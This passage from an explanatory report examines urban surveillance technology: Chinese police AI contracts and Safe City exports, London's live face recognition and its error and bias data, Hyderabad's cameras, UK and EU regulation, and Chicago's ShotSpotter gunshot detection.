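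The benefits to companies were clearer. Two years after a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and about five were for commercial customers. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to large amounts of data, which they can use to develop other products. Companies gained less if their first contract in a place with similar unrest came from a non-police body.

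Winning a police contract also made a company three or four percentage points more likely to begin exporting, which the economists describe as a tripling. But there were only 176 export deals among 7,837 companies. The evidence supports the finding that police demand helped pay for products that companies then sold elsewhere, sometimes abroad. The economists don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on artificial intelligence or that its industry depends mainly on repression.

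### Safe cities for export

Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, sells a security-focused version of the smart city that it calls the Safe City. A package can include a command centre, cameras, face and plate recognition, crowd monitoring and software that monitors social media. Buyers have included Laos and Mauritius. Kerley reports in *Smart Cities and Democratic Vulnerabilities* that the packages have spread particularly in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rates "Not Free" or "Partly Free". Kerley works for the National Endowment for Democracy, a US foundation that promotes democracy abroad and is funded mainly by Congress.

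Many critics fear that these sales export a way of governing as well as equipment, an argument usually called digital authoritarianism. Kerley takes its most interesting version from Samantha Hoffman, a researcher on the Chinese state, who argues that smart-city technology can combine ordinary public services with authoritarian power in the same device. An electricity meter that gives the utility more accurate readings can also help police spot "abnormal" use that might indicate an illegal gathering. Xinjiang's platform has a screen for this purpose. Hoffman also argues that data Chinese companies collect legitimately abroad could help the Chinese state refine its propaganda.

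The best evidence that surveillance practices are exported along with equipment is a 2019 Wall Street Journal report that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents. If the report is right, Huawei supplied expertise as well as cameras. An alleged back door in a Pakistani police database is weaker evidence. Kerley presents it as fact, but the newspaper story behind the claim was about a lawsuit that accused Huawei of installing it.

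Other researchers put more weight on what buyers want. Kuala Lumpur chose Alibaba's City Brain in 2018, and the Malaysian authorities had it limited to traffic, urban planning and the environment, so they could evidently buy the platform without its police functions. The political scientist Steven Feldstein, whom Kerley also cites, found a strong relationship between restrictions on political liberty and later abuse of surveillance technology. That suggests examining the buyer's courts, press and opposition before the vendor's nationality. In Uganda and Zambia, too, surveillance of opponents depended on someone in government wanting it.

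Buyers' motives probably explain more, but sellers also influence what officials do with a system through training, default settings and maintenance contracts. Flock's search settings opened Mountain View's cameras to agencies that the city had never approved, with no foreign government involved. Dependence on a supplier is more serious when the supplier answers to a powerful state, which could threaten to withdraw service as a form of diplomatic pressure. That fear is reasonable, though none of these cases shows that Beijing has done this.

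Secrecy is a problem with Chinese and non-Chinese vendors alike. Governments in Mauritius and Serbia made high-level deals with Chinese companies that bypassed normal purchasing rules, according to Kerley, but Brazilian cities have also been reluctant to disclose contracts with a mix of vendors. Torontonians waited nine months to read their public corporation's agreement with an American company.

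Western companies have also sold to the Chinese state. The American firm Thermo Fisher supplied Xinjiang's police with some of their DNA sequencers while the authorities were building a system to process residents' samples. Germany's Bosch provided security systems for the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. Akbari and Murakami Wood's *Smart Cities as Control Cities* treats American policing software and Chinese safe cities as parts of one pattern, in which governments use the same technology for control at home and influence abroad. The comparison helps explain where the technology comes from, but the consequences for people differ. A driver in Tulsa County whom police had tracked without a warrant was able to get a judge to throw out the evidence.

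China has also taken ideas about policing from abroad. In 2003 its Ministry of Public Security began to adopt "intelligence-led policing", which puts the collection and sharing of information at the centre of police decisions. British police pioneered the method in the 1990s.

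## London and Hyderabad: face recognition in the street

The Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, uses live face recognition as a form of intelligence-led policing. It chooses a street from crime data, sets up cameras there and compares the face of everyone who walks past with a list of people it wants to find. Retrospective face recognition searches a database of known faces for a match to a recorded picture of an unknown person. The Met publishes the alerts and arrests from each live deployment, so outsiders can check its calculations. Hyderabad, in southern India, has a far larger camera network and far fewer published figures. One resident has gone to court over whether any law allows the city's police to use the technology.

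### How a face becomes an alert

Face-recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, a "biometric template", so that two pictures of one person produce similar lists. Two judges described the Met's system in the High Court's *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of The Metropolis* (2026):

1. Officers choose images for a watchlist, and the software makes a template from each.
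2. A camera films people as they walk through a small zone, and the software makes a template of each face.
3. The software compares that template with those on the watchlist and produces a similarity score.
4. If the score exceeds a preset number, the threshold, the system sends an alert.
5. Specially trained officers compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person.

If a passer-by doesn't trigger an alert, the system immediately deletes their template and blurs their face on the operator's screen. The Met deletes each watchlist within 24 hours and nearly all footage within 31 days. NEC, a Japanese company, supplies the algorithm, but the police choose the watchlist, the street and the threshold, so corporate control matters less here than in Flock's network.

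No threshold prevents every mistake, because poor light or ten years of ageing can lower a wanted person's score, and two strangers can look alike enough to score highly. Raising the threshold cuts false alerts but misses more wanted people. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Met's system on about 400 volunteers and published the results in 2023. With the threshold at 0.60 and 10,000 faces on the watchlist, the system recognised 89 per cent of the listed people who passed and wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. With 1,000 faces on the list, it wrongly flagged one in 60,000. At 0.64, the threshold the Met has used throughout 2026, the testers saw no false alerts.

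### One deployment at the Notting Hill Carnival

On 31 August 2026, the second day of London's largest street festival, police ran live facial recognition cameras on Bishops Bridge Road for nine hours. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) gives the results.

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Faces seen (estimate) | 36,938 |
| Watchlist size | 18,681 |
| Alerts | 21 |
| Correct alerts | 20 |
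| False alerts | 1 |
| Arrests | 10 |
| Other outcomes | 4 |
| No action | 7 |

The Met gives the false alert rate as 0.0027 per cent, which is its one false alert divided by all the faces scanned. The share of alerts that were wrong, one in 21 or about 5 per cent, matters more to anyone an officer approaches after an alert. That is a good result given that only about one face in 1,800 set off a correct alert.

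This requires a very strict threshold. Checking 36,938 faces against 18,681 templates takes about 690 million comparisons, so one error per million would have produced nearly 700 false alerts. At a threshold of 0.60, the laboratory's results suggest about a dozen false alerts, after allowing for the longer watchlist.

The table doesn't include the number of people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert, because nobody knows it. If the system detected 80 per cent of those on the watchlist who passed, the 20 correct alerts would mean that about 25 had passed and the system had missed five.

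A correct alert also doesn't always identify a fugitive. Watchlists include people subject to court orders, and officers may stop them just to check that they are complying. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police stopped 86 registered sex offenders at the carnival and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Across four sites and two days, the Met recorded 129 arrests, 221 alerts and one confirmed false alert.

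### What the police gain

Police defend the technology by pointing to arrests like these. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) lists 203 deployments, 2,077 alerts and 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the total number of arrests from live face recognition by then at more than 1,400, with over 1,000 people charged or cautioned. The cameras do something that ordinary patrols can't, because no officer could memorise 18,000 faces.

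The arrest totals don't show how many of these people police would have caught anyway, or what else the officers could have done with their time. The Met says the cameras let it do more for public safety. Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argues in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026) that the Met can't prove this without publishing the cost of deployments.

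The Metropolitan Police's evidence that the cameras reduce crime comes mainly from Croydon, in south London, where the force tried fixed cameras instead of vans from October 2025 to March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests. The force's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls by 21 per cent. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that the cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert.

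The fall in crime is weak evidence that the cameras work because the Met did not compare Croydon with similar places without them. It chose Croydon partly because crime there was high, and unusually high figures often fall on their own. Each deployment also put extra officers on the street. The arrests are much better evidence, since officers can connect each one to an alert.

### Expansion

The Met first tried live face recognition in 2016 and made it a regular tool in January 2020. The claimants' barrister in the High Court case said the force used it 231 times in 2025 (O'Brien, 2026, *Met Police win landmark court case over use of live facial recognition*). By the end of August 2026, the Met's deployment record already had about 240 entries for the year.

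The Met also plans fixed cameras across the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. Officers could move them as crime patterns change. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), a news digest, reports that the Oxford Street cameras were due in December. Operators watch the fixed cameras remotely, which frees the vans for use elsewhere. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of vans in England and Wales.

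A third method lets an officer photograph someone and search for a match on the spot. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, reported in November that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trying it on London's streets, and objected that it permits intrusive scans without consent. The force describes it as a six-month trial.

Londoners' views on face recognition depend on the question asked. The government says its consultation found strong support for the technology alongside demand for better safeguards. *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners had concerns, including errors, racial bias and privacy, though people with these concerns can still support face recognition.

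### Error rates by ethnicity

The best-known evidence of bias is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested how accurately three companies' software classified people as men or women, using 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The worst system misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, while none of the three misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

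The study tested whether software could guess a person's sex, which is a different task from matching a face to a watchlist. Its results are also out of date. The companies improved quickly, and a follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini in 2019 found much smaller gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested face matching that same year and found that many algorithms produced ten to a hundred times as many false matches for some groups as for others. A few of the most accurate algorithms showed almost no difference.

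The results of the British tests also depend on the algorithm and the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's live system and found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false alerts at thresholds of 0.60 or above. At 0.58 and 0.56, Black volunteers set off significantly more false alerts than white or Asian volunteers.

An older algorithm, which police use to search the national database of custody photographs, did much worse. The Home Office published the laboratory's results in December 2025. At a low threshold, 0.04 per cent of searches for white people produced false positives, compared with 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. The rate was 9.9 per cent for Black women and 0.4 per cent for Black men. In the House of Lords, a peer raised the figure for Black women and called it "a civil rights issue", according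 to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026).

The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent. Police therefore chose more leads over fairer errors, and did so without telling the public. The Home Office now has a replacement that it describes as accurate and unbiased, which forces can start using in 2027.

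The Met uses a strict setting for live face recognition, but BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant.

The second part of that reply is hard to accept. If false alerts fell on passers-by at random, about half the passers-by would have to be Black for there to be a one-in-twenty chance that eight or more of ten false alerts fell on Black people. At the 2021 census, 13.5 per cent of Londoners were Black, and no borough had a share above about 27 per cent.

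The algorithm might not be the cause. Software confuses people more easily with others of the same ethnicity, sex and age, so if Black people are over-represented on the watchlist, a Black passer-by has more possible lookalikes on it than a white one. Police could then stop more innocent Black people even if the software were equally accurate at comparing any two faces. To find out, researchers would need the ethnic make-up of the watchlists and the crowds as well as the test scores.

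### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court's summary of its judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The officers were supposed to catch the software's mistakes, but an officer comparing pictures of two brothers sees the same resemblance that led to the match.

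Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in the *Bridges* case because its rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy, which it rewrote in September 2024, still left officers too much choice. The policy allows live face recognition at crime or missing-person hotspots, to protect major events and critical infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a wanted person will be present.

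The case centred on the Met's hotspot rule. The Met divides London into hexagons about 400 metres across and scores each by the number of crimes over three years, their seriousness and the number of days on which they occurred. A hexagon can be a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rise in that rate, is in the top quarter for its local policing area.

On 21 April 2026 the court dismissed the claim. It held that the rules on purpose, watchlists, places and senior approval together prevented arbitrary decisions, and noted that police had to consider the effect on protest each time. It also rejected the argument that the policy let officers go wherever there were crowds, because many busy places don't qualify as hotspots.

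The policy is stricter than the one in *Bridges*. But a rule based on the top quarter of each area guarantees that every area has hotspots, including the safest ones. This spreads the cameras more fairly across London, but it also means police can always justify taking them somewhere in every part of the city.

The judges did not decide whether the cameras' benefits justify the loss of privacy. The claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under equality law. *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) examines the questions that this narrow challenge left open. The court also declined to speculate about where permanent camera systems, such as the one in Croydon, might lead. *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* (Local Government Lawyer, 2026) reports that both claimants planned to appeal.

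In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that face recognition has a negligible effect on a passer-by whose template the system deletes at once, and that this effect does not become weightier because thousands of others experience it too. This is a deeper difficulty for structural critics, because if the court is right, scanning another million faces adds nothing to the harm. The Oklahoma judge who excluded Flock evidence reasoned the opposite way, treating the collection of data on everyone as the main problem.

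### Hyderabad's cameras

Hyderabad's camera network grew partly through private owners. A 2013 state law requires busy premises to install cameras and give police the footage on request. In August 2022 Telangana opened a police command centre in the city, and Amnesty International reported that the centre could process feeds from up to 600,000 cameras at once. That figure is the centre's capacity and does not show how many cameras have face recognition.

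Telangana's police have had face recognition on their phones since 2018, eight years before London's handheld trial. The app, TSCOP, lets an officer photograph a person and search police databases. The force has also used face matching to trace missing children, a use few people would oppose.

In May 2021, during a Covid lockdown, police stopped S. Q. Masood, a social activist, in Hyderabad's old quarter. They asked him to take off his mask, and when he refused, they photographed him anyway. Masood wrote to the police commissioner to ask for the legal basis and received no reply. With help from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital-rights group, he petitioned the Telangana High Court. In January 2022, the court asked the state to respond. Three years later he was still waiting for a ruling.

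Masood's petition relies on a 2017 decision in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a constitutional right. The state may limit that right only through a law, for a legitimate aim and in a proportionate way. Masood argues that no law authorises face recognition by Telangana's police, whereas Thompson argued about whether a published policy was precise enough. India's 2023 data protection law may not help Masood, since it lets the central government exempt state agencies.

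The evidence on where the cameras are is suggestive but limited. For Amnesty's 2021 study, volunteers mapped outdoor cameras in Kala Pathar and Kishan Bagh, two neighbourhoods with large Muslim populations. Amnesty estimated that the cameras covered 53.7 per cent of the first and 62.7 per cent of the second. These figures are high, but without the same count in a rich district they can't show that Muslim areas have more cameras. A 2021 study of Delhi by Jai Vipra of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy compared areas by police resources rather than cameras. It found that the most heavily policed areas had more Muslim residents than the city average, and concluded that face recognition would almost inevitably affect Muslims more.

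### Datta on India's smart cities

The geographer Ayona Datta argues that critics who treat the smart city as a Western corporate product miss what Indian governments want from it. Datta's *New urban utopias of postcolonial India* (2015) studied Dholera, a new city planned on farmland in Gujarat. The state presented rapid urban growth as a business opportunity, which Datta calls "entrepreneurial urbanization", and passed a law to speed up land assembly. Farmers who protested against losing their fields came to be seen as obstacles to progress. Datta places Dholera in a long line of planned towns that Indian governments built after independence to show that the country was modern.

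The critique is postcolonial because it concerns how a state uses land laws and planning methods inherited from colonial rule on its own citizens. India's Smart Cities Mission, which began in 2015 and covered 100 cities, consulted residents online and by other means. Datta later examined the "smart citizen" such programmes favour, who has a phone and the confidence to use official websites. A street vendor with neither is less likely to shape the plan.

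Datta's argument doesn't fully fit Hyderabad. The city was not one of the 100 in the end, its police built the command centre under a state programme, and installing cameras didn't require clearing farmland. But unlike the corporate account, Datta's argument explains why an elected government would want a landmark tower full of screens even if no company were pushing for one. Rio's mayors had similar reasons.

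### If the errors were equal

Simone Browne's *Dark Matters* (2015) places modern surveillance in the history of slavery. New York's 18th-century lantern laws required enslaved Black and Indigenous people to carry a light after dark unless a white person was with them. Browne treats these laws and the branding of enslaved people as precursors of biometric identification. She uses the term "racializing surveillance" for surveillance that helps to define race by sorting people into those who belong in a place and those who must explain being there.

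Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology* (2019) coined "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequalities while people regard them as more objective than the openly discriminatory systems they replace. The name refers to the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States. In Benjamin's account, this can happen without a prejudiced programmer, because a system can learn from unequal records or its designers can ignore the differences between people's circumstances.

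Equal error rates would partly answer Browne's criticism that biometric systems treat white faces as the norm. They would also have helped Thompson if the improved system could tell brothers apart. They wouldn't affect a modern equivalent of the lantern laws, which did not depend on mistaken identity. They could strengthen Benjamin's argument, since a test showing no bias makes it easier to present a watchlist as neutral. Custody photographs record whom police have arrested, so an accurate search of them passes on any bias in those arrests.

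The evidence on whether this happens in London is mixed. By the end of August, police had taken the cameras to North End in Croydon about 25 times in 2026 and to Richmond, one of the richest boroughs, once. But they had also scanned shoppers in Knightsbridge and Sloane Square and repeatedly visited Oxford Circus. Victims report most thefts and assaults, so maps of those crimes depend less on where officers patrol than maps of drug offences do. The Met's list of hotspot offences includes both kinds of crime, as well as immigration offences.

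Defenders can also argue that the groups most exposed to the cameras may gain the most protection from them. Black Londoners are much more likely than others to be victims of homicide, and some of them will want a violent suspect off their high street more than they mind a camera. This is a serious argument for searching for violent suspects, but it does little to justify watchlists that also cover theft and immigration offences. Even if error rates are equal across groups, critics can still object to who is on the lists, where the cameras are used and what the consequences are. Supporting those objections requires figures on each that the Met's deployment record doesn't give.

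### New rules in Britain and the European Union

Britain has no law specifically about police face recognition. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, the government promised one. It intends to

- set up an independent watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology;
- require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race;
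- issue a legal code of practice for police and another for businesses such as shops.

The law would also require police to use face recognition proportionately and be led by intelligence, which the Home Office explains as using it only when officers believe wanted people could be present. That could be true of almost any busy street in a city of nine million, so the protection will depend on the code. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but noted that the government had not explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, or whether the watchdog would have enough money. As of 17 November, the Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament.

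Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the civil liberties group's response to the consultation, asks for a law inspired by the EU's AI Act. That Act bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition, in publicly accessible places. It allows exceptions where the use is strictly necessary for

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
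- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, a member state must first pass its own law permitting the use. Police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Many of the Met's deployments would break these rules, because senior officers approve them and ordinary theft isn't on the EU's list.

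The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines for breaking it became possible that August. It doesn't cover searches of recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk. In March 2025 Hungary passed a law that let police use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride marches. Critics argued that searching pictures soon after an event would defeat the purpose of the Act's ban.

The Act does require police to seek approval for many searches of recorded footage, but this duty has not yet started. It is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Until then, police in the EU must follow existing data protection and national law when they search recordings of a crowd.

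## Chicago: microphones that listen for gunshots

Gunshot detection alerts police that somebody has probably fired a gun at a particular spot, and officers then deal with whoever is there. Unlike face recognition in London, which police use with a list of people, it identifies nobody. Critics therefore object mainly to how it affects places and the people who live in them.

Chicago has bought gunshot detection technology three times, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). In 2003 the city fitted detectors to some police cameras, but later judged the detectors too expensive and ineffective. In 2012 police installed sensors from ShotSpotter, a California company now called SoundThinking, in parts of four police districts. A $33 million contract in 2018 extended the network to 12 of the city's 22 districts,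 about 100 square miles, and made Chicago the company's largest customer. Mayor Brandon Johnson, who had promised during his campaign to cancel the contract, switched the system off in September 2024. In November 2026 the city's voters asked for the return of gunshot detection.

### Locating the sound

The sensors are microphones with small computers and satellite clocks, mounted on rooftops and utility poles. A gunshot reaches nearer sensors first, and the differences between arrival times reveal where it came from. For two sensors at distances d₁ and d₂ from the gun, which detect the shot at times t₁ and t₂,

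d₂ − d₁ = c(t₂ − t₁),

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second at 20°C. If the second sensor picks up the bang one second after the first, the gun was 343 metres closer to the first. Every point that fits lies on a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives another curve, and the shooter is where the curves cross. Sometimes they cross twice, and a fourth sensor settles which crossing is right.

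Buildings complicate this because a sensor may pick up an echo that has travelled further than the direct sound. The software looks for the largest group of arrival times consistent with one location and discards the rest.

Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, who all worked for ShotSpotter, analysed a Pittsburgh test of the method in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021). In December 2018 police fired 324 shots into bullet traps from nine places. The live system detected every burst and located 96.9 per cent of them to within 25 metres. That is impressive, but the wind was light and Pittsburgh's sensors were unusually dense. The test could measure how often the system misses or misplaces a shot, but not how often it mistakes a firework for one, because every sound was a real gunshot.

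### Deciding whether it was a gunshot

Software does the first classification, using two seconds of audio from each of the two nearest sensors. It turns each clip into a picture made of 19 tiles, which show the sound wave, its frequencies and various facts about the incident. A neural network designed to classify images then labels each picture as gunfire or something else. The system combines the two results to minimise missed gunshots, which tends to increase false alarms.

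The network learned from recordings that ShotSpotter's staff had labelled by ear. Calhoun and colleagues acknowledge that in the vast majority of cases nobody had shell casings or video to check the label against, so some of the training data are probably wrong. If reviewers regularly mistake a certain kind of firework for a gun, the network will learn the same mistake.

Some tiles record recent incidents nearby. This is sensible because shootings cluster in time and place, but it also means earlier alerts may make the next loud noise on the same street more likely to be classified as gunfire. The company's engineers did not report testing for this effect.

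A ShotSpotter employee, whom the company calls an acoustic expert, then listens to the recording and decides whether to alert the police. In Chicago, alerts went to analysts in district centres that also handled crime forecasting, and the city's emergency office sent officers with the same priority as for a gun crime in progress.

### Who lived under the sensors

The 12 districts covered much of the South and West Sides. The MacArthur Justice Center, a civil rights law firm, found that they had the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. They also had most of the city's shootings, and the company says that police use gun violence data to choose the coverage area. The districts fit both descriptions because gun violence in Chicago is extremely concentrated in poor Black neighbourhoods.

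The microphones covered only some police districts. On the South Side, a car backfiring could trigger an alert and bring police, while on most of the North Side police came only if somebody called. The alert totals therefore can't show how much more gunfire the covered districts had than the rest of the city.

### What officers found

The inspector general's office studied all 50,176 alerts that led to a police dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021. In 4,556 of those cases, officers reported a crime that probably involved a gun.

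The 4,556 cases are 9.1 per cent of all alerts and 10.9 per cent of the 41,830 alerts with a recorded outcome. People often wrongly pair the 9.1 per cent with the 41,830. The office's own summary contributed to this confusion by giving both numbers in one sentence.

Which percentage is fairer depends on the 8,346 alerts with no outcome. The office also kept 8,379 records that the dispatch system had tagged as duplicates. The two counts are so close that these may be largely the same records, although the office didn't say so. If they are, most of the missing outcomes belong to second entries for incidents already in the data, and 10.9 per cent is the fairer figure. Even if every alert with no outcome had been a gun crime, gun crimes would have made up only about 26 per cent of alerts.

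The MacArthur Justice Center had reported in May 2021 that 85.6 per cent of alerts from July 2019 to April 2021 produced no criminal case report. The two results agree closely, but they are not fully independent because both rely on the city's dispatch records.

The analysis was part of a court brief supporting Michael Williams, whom prosecutors had charged with murder partly on ShotSpotter evidence. His lawyers alleged that the software had classified the sound as a firework and a reviewer had overruled it. The company denied altering evidence. Williams spent almost a year in jail before prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence.

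ShotSpotter replied that officers often find nothing after a real shooting because people run away, bystanders don't want to talk, and revolvers leave no casings. The company advertised 97 per cent accuracy and hired a consultancy, Edgeworth Analytics, which confirmed the figure. But the calculation counted an error only when a police department reported one. An officer who finds an empty corner and no casings can't know that the sound was a firework, and has little reason to report an error.

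The company's figure is based on the assumption that an alert was correct if the customer reported no error, and critics sometimes assume an alert was false if police found nothing at the scene. Neither assumption is sound. Between about a tenth and nearly all of Chicago's alerts were real gunshots, and the published records aren't enough to narrow that range much.

Mayor Johnson went further than the evidence when he said the system did not lead to arrests. In 1,056 of the incidents, officers filed at least one stop report under the same event number as the alert. They made an arrest in 244 of these incidents and recovered a gun in 152. They patted somebody down in 825, so most of the searches for weapons found none.

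At the contract's $11 million a year, the city paid roughly $310 per alert, or $3,400 for each report of a gun crime, not counting officers' time. That would be cheap if the alerts saved lives. The Chicago Office of Inspector General concluded that the data did not clearly demonstrate the system's value to police, and that the department's poor records might make that value impossible to judge. By then the city had extended the contract by two years.

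### Faster to gunfire, slower to other calls

Supporters' best argument is that people rarely call the police about gunfire. A 2016 Brookings Institution study of Washington, DC, found that 12.4 per cent of shooting incidents led to a 911 call. But the study counted shootings using ShotSpotter's own data, so if some of those alerts were false, residents reported a larger share of the real gunfire than the study suggests.

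Two studies in the inspector general's report found little effect on crime. In St Louis, the sensors increased police responses to reported gunfire by 80 per cent but did not significantly reduce crime. A comparison of 68 large metropolitan counties from 1999 to 2016 found no significant effect on gun homicides or arrests.

The criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues later evaluated the technology in Chicago and Kansas City, Missouri. Officers reached the scene faster and recovered more ballistic evidence, as the company had promised, but shootings did not fall and police did not solve a larger share of them. That is disappointing because police buy the product to catch gunmen, and casings are useful mainly if they help identify the shooter.

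All those extra trips take officers away from other work. Chicago's districts received sensors at different times, which the economists Toshio Ferrazares and Michael Topper used to estimate the effect. After the sensors arrived, they estimated, officers took nearly two minutes longer to reach the most urgent 911 calls, and the chance of an arrest on those calls fell by about 9 per cent.

Response times after the city switched the system off point the same way. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* finds that police responded to urgent calls in areas that had sensors 4.2 minutes faster on average after the removal. The change is too large to credit to the removal alone. Shootings also fell sharply over the same period, which would have freed officers.

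However, *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* (Hecke, 2026) counts 98 cases since the shutdown in which people shot in the old coverage area appear to have waited a long time for help, often because nobody had called 911. Of these victims, 61 per cent died, compared with 21 per cent of everyone shot in the city in 2026. The comparison exaggerates the effect of the delay, because badly wounded people are less able to phone for help and so more likely to be among the 98. Still, an alert would probably have brought officers to some of them sooner, and average response times don't reflect that loss.

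### When the alerts become a reason to stop people

The inspector general's office also searched officers' written accounts of stops for mentions of ShotSpotter. It found 1,366 reports besides those for stops it could match to an alert, and read a sample of 72. In 10 of the 72, officers cited the general frequency of alerts in the area as a reason for the stop or for how they conducted it.

One officer patrolling an area "known for its high volume of Shot Spotter notifications" saw a car parked more than 12 inches from the kerb. The passenger adjusted his waistband and his hands trembled. The officer patted him down, found no weapon and let him go with a warning. In another report a man swore at officers and raised his middle finger. They patted him down, citing many alerts and gang activity nearby, and again found no weapon. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who had run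 from officers and thrown a gun onto a roof.

If the sample is typical, there were about 190 such stops in 17 months. That is not many for a city of Chicago's size, but it excludes stops where officers had the alerts in mind and didn't write it down. The legal effect could be larger than one would expect from that number. The US Supreme Court has held that being in a high-crime area can't justify a stop by itself but can count towards the suspicion that police need. A map of unverified alerts can make an area look high-crime, so police then need slightly less evidence from a resident's own behavior to justify a stop there.

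### How a feedback loop works

These stops also create new records, and a department may use its records to decide where to patrol next. Ensign, Friedler and Neville, in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this process for software that forecasts crime. They used an urn, a standard device in probability theory. For two districts, A and B, the model works as follows:

1. An urn contains balls marked A and balls marked B, which represent past crime records.
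2. Each day the department draws a ball, puts it back, and sends officers to the district marked on it.
3. If the officers discover a crime there, the department adds another ball for that district.
4. The next day's draw uses the new mixture.

Suppose that a patrol finds a crime on 60 per cent of visits to A and 50 per cent of visits to B. The urn starts with ten balls for each, and the department sends out 100 patrols in each round. These are the average results, rounded:

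| Round | Patrols to A and B | Crimes found in A and B | Balls for A and B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 25 | 40 and 35 |
| 2 | 53 and 47 | 32 and 23 | 72 and 58 |
| 3 | 55 and 45 | 33 and 22 | 105 and 81 |
| 4 | 57 and 43 | 34 and 22 | 139 and 102 |

If patrols were divided in proportion to the crime rates, A would get 54.5 per cent of them. A's share passes that level in the third round and keeps rising, because officers find more crime in A partly by being there more often. After 100 rounds A gets about 70 per cent. In the long run the model sends every patrol to A, however small the difference in crime rates. If the two rates were equal, the shares would settle at a level that depended on luck in the early rounds.

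The loop is slow when the rates are close, and a real police chief would probably notice if B had no patrols. But 70 per cent would not look absurd to anyone, and the department's own records would seem to support it.

The proposed correction is to discount discoveries in places that police visit often. When officers find a crime in A, the department adds a ball with a probability equal to B's current share of the urn. For crimes in B, it uses A's share. In the third round A has 55.2 per cent of the balls, so the department would count 44.8 per cent of A's 33 discoveries, about 14.8, and 55.2 per cent of B's 22, about 12.4. Those numbers are in the ratio 6 to 5, the same as the true rates. With the correction in place from the start, A's share would settle at 54.5 per cent. A city could apply this to the data it feeds into a vendor's software without seeing the code.

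Residents also report crimes, and their reports don't depend on where police patrol. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the feedback loop but can't remove it without a correction.

Gunshot sensors are more like residents' reports in this respect, because the microphones are always on and sending more officers to a street doesn't produce more alerts there. In theory, a department that replaced officers' discoveries with sensor data would weaken its feedback loop. But Chicago's loop ran through two other channels. Police chose where to put the sensors, and officers then treated alerts as a reason to stop people, which generated records of drugs and guns in those places. The discounting rule would help with the second channel but not the first, because weighting can't supply missing data from districts without microphones.

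The rule also does not correct for differences in how officers discover crime. If officers in A search people for cannabis and officers in B ignore it, the corrected urn will reflect that difference in policing.

### The Oakland simulation

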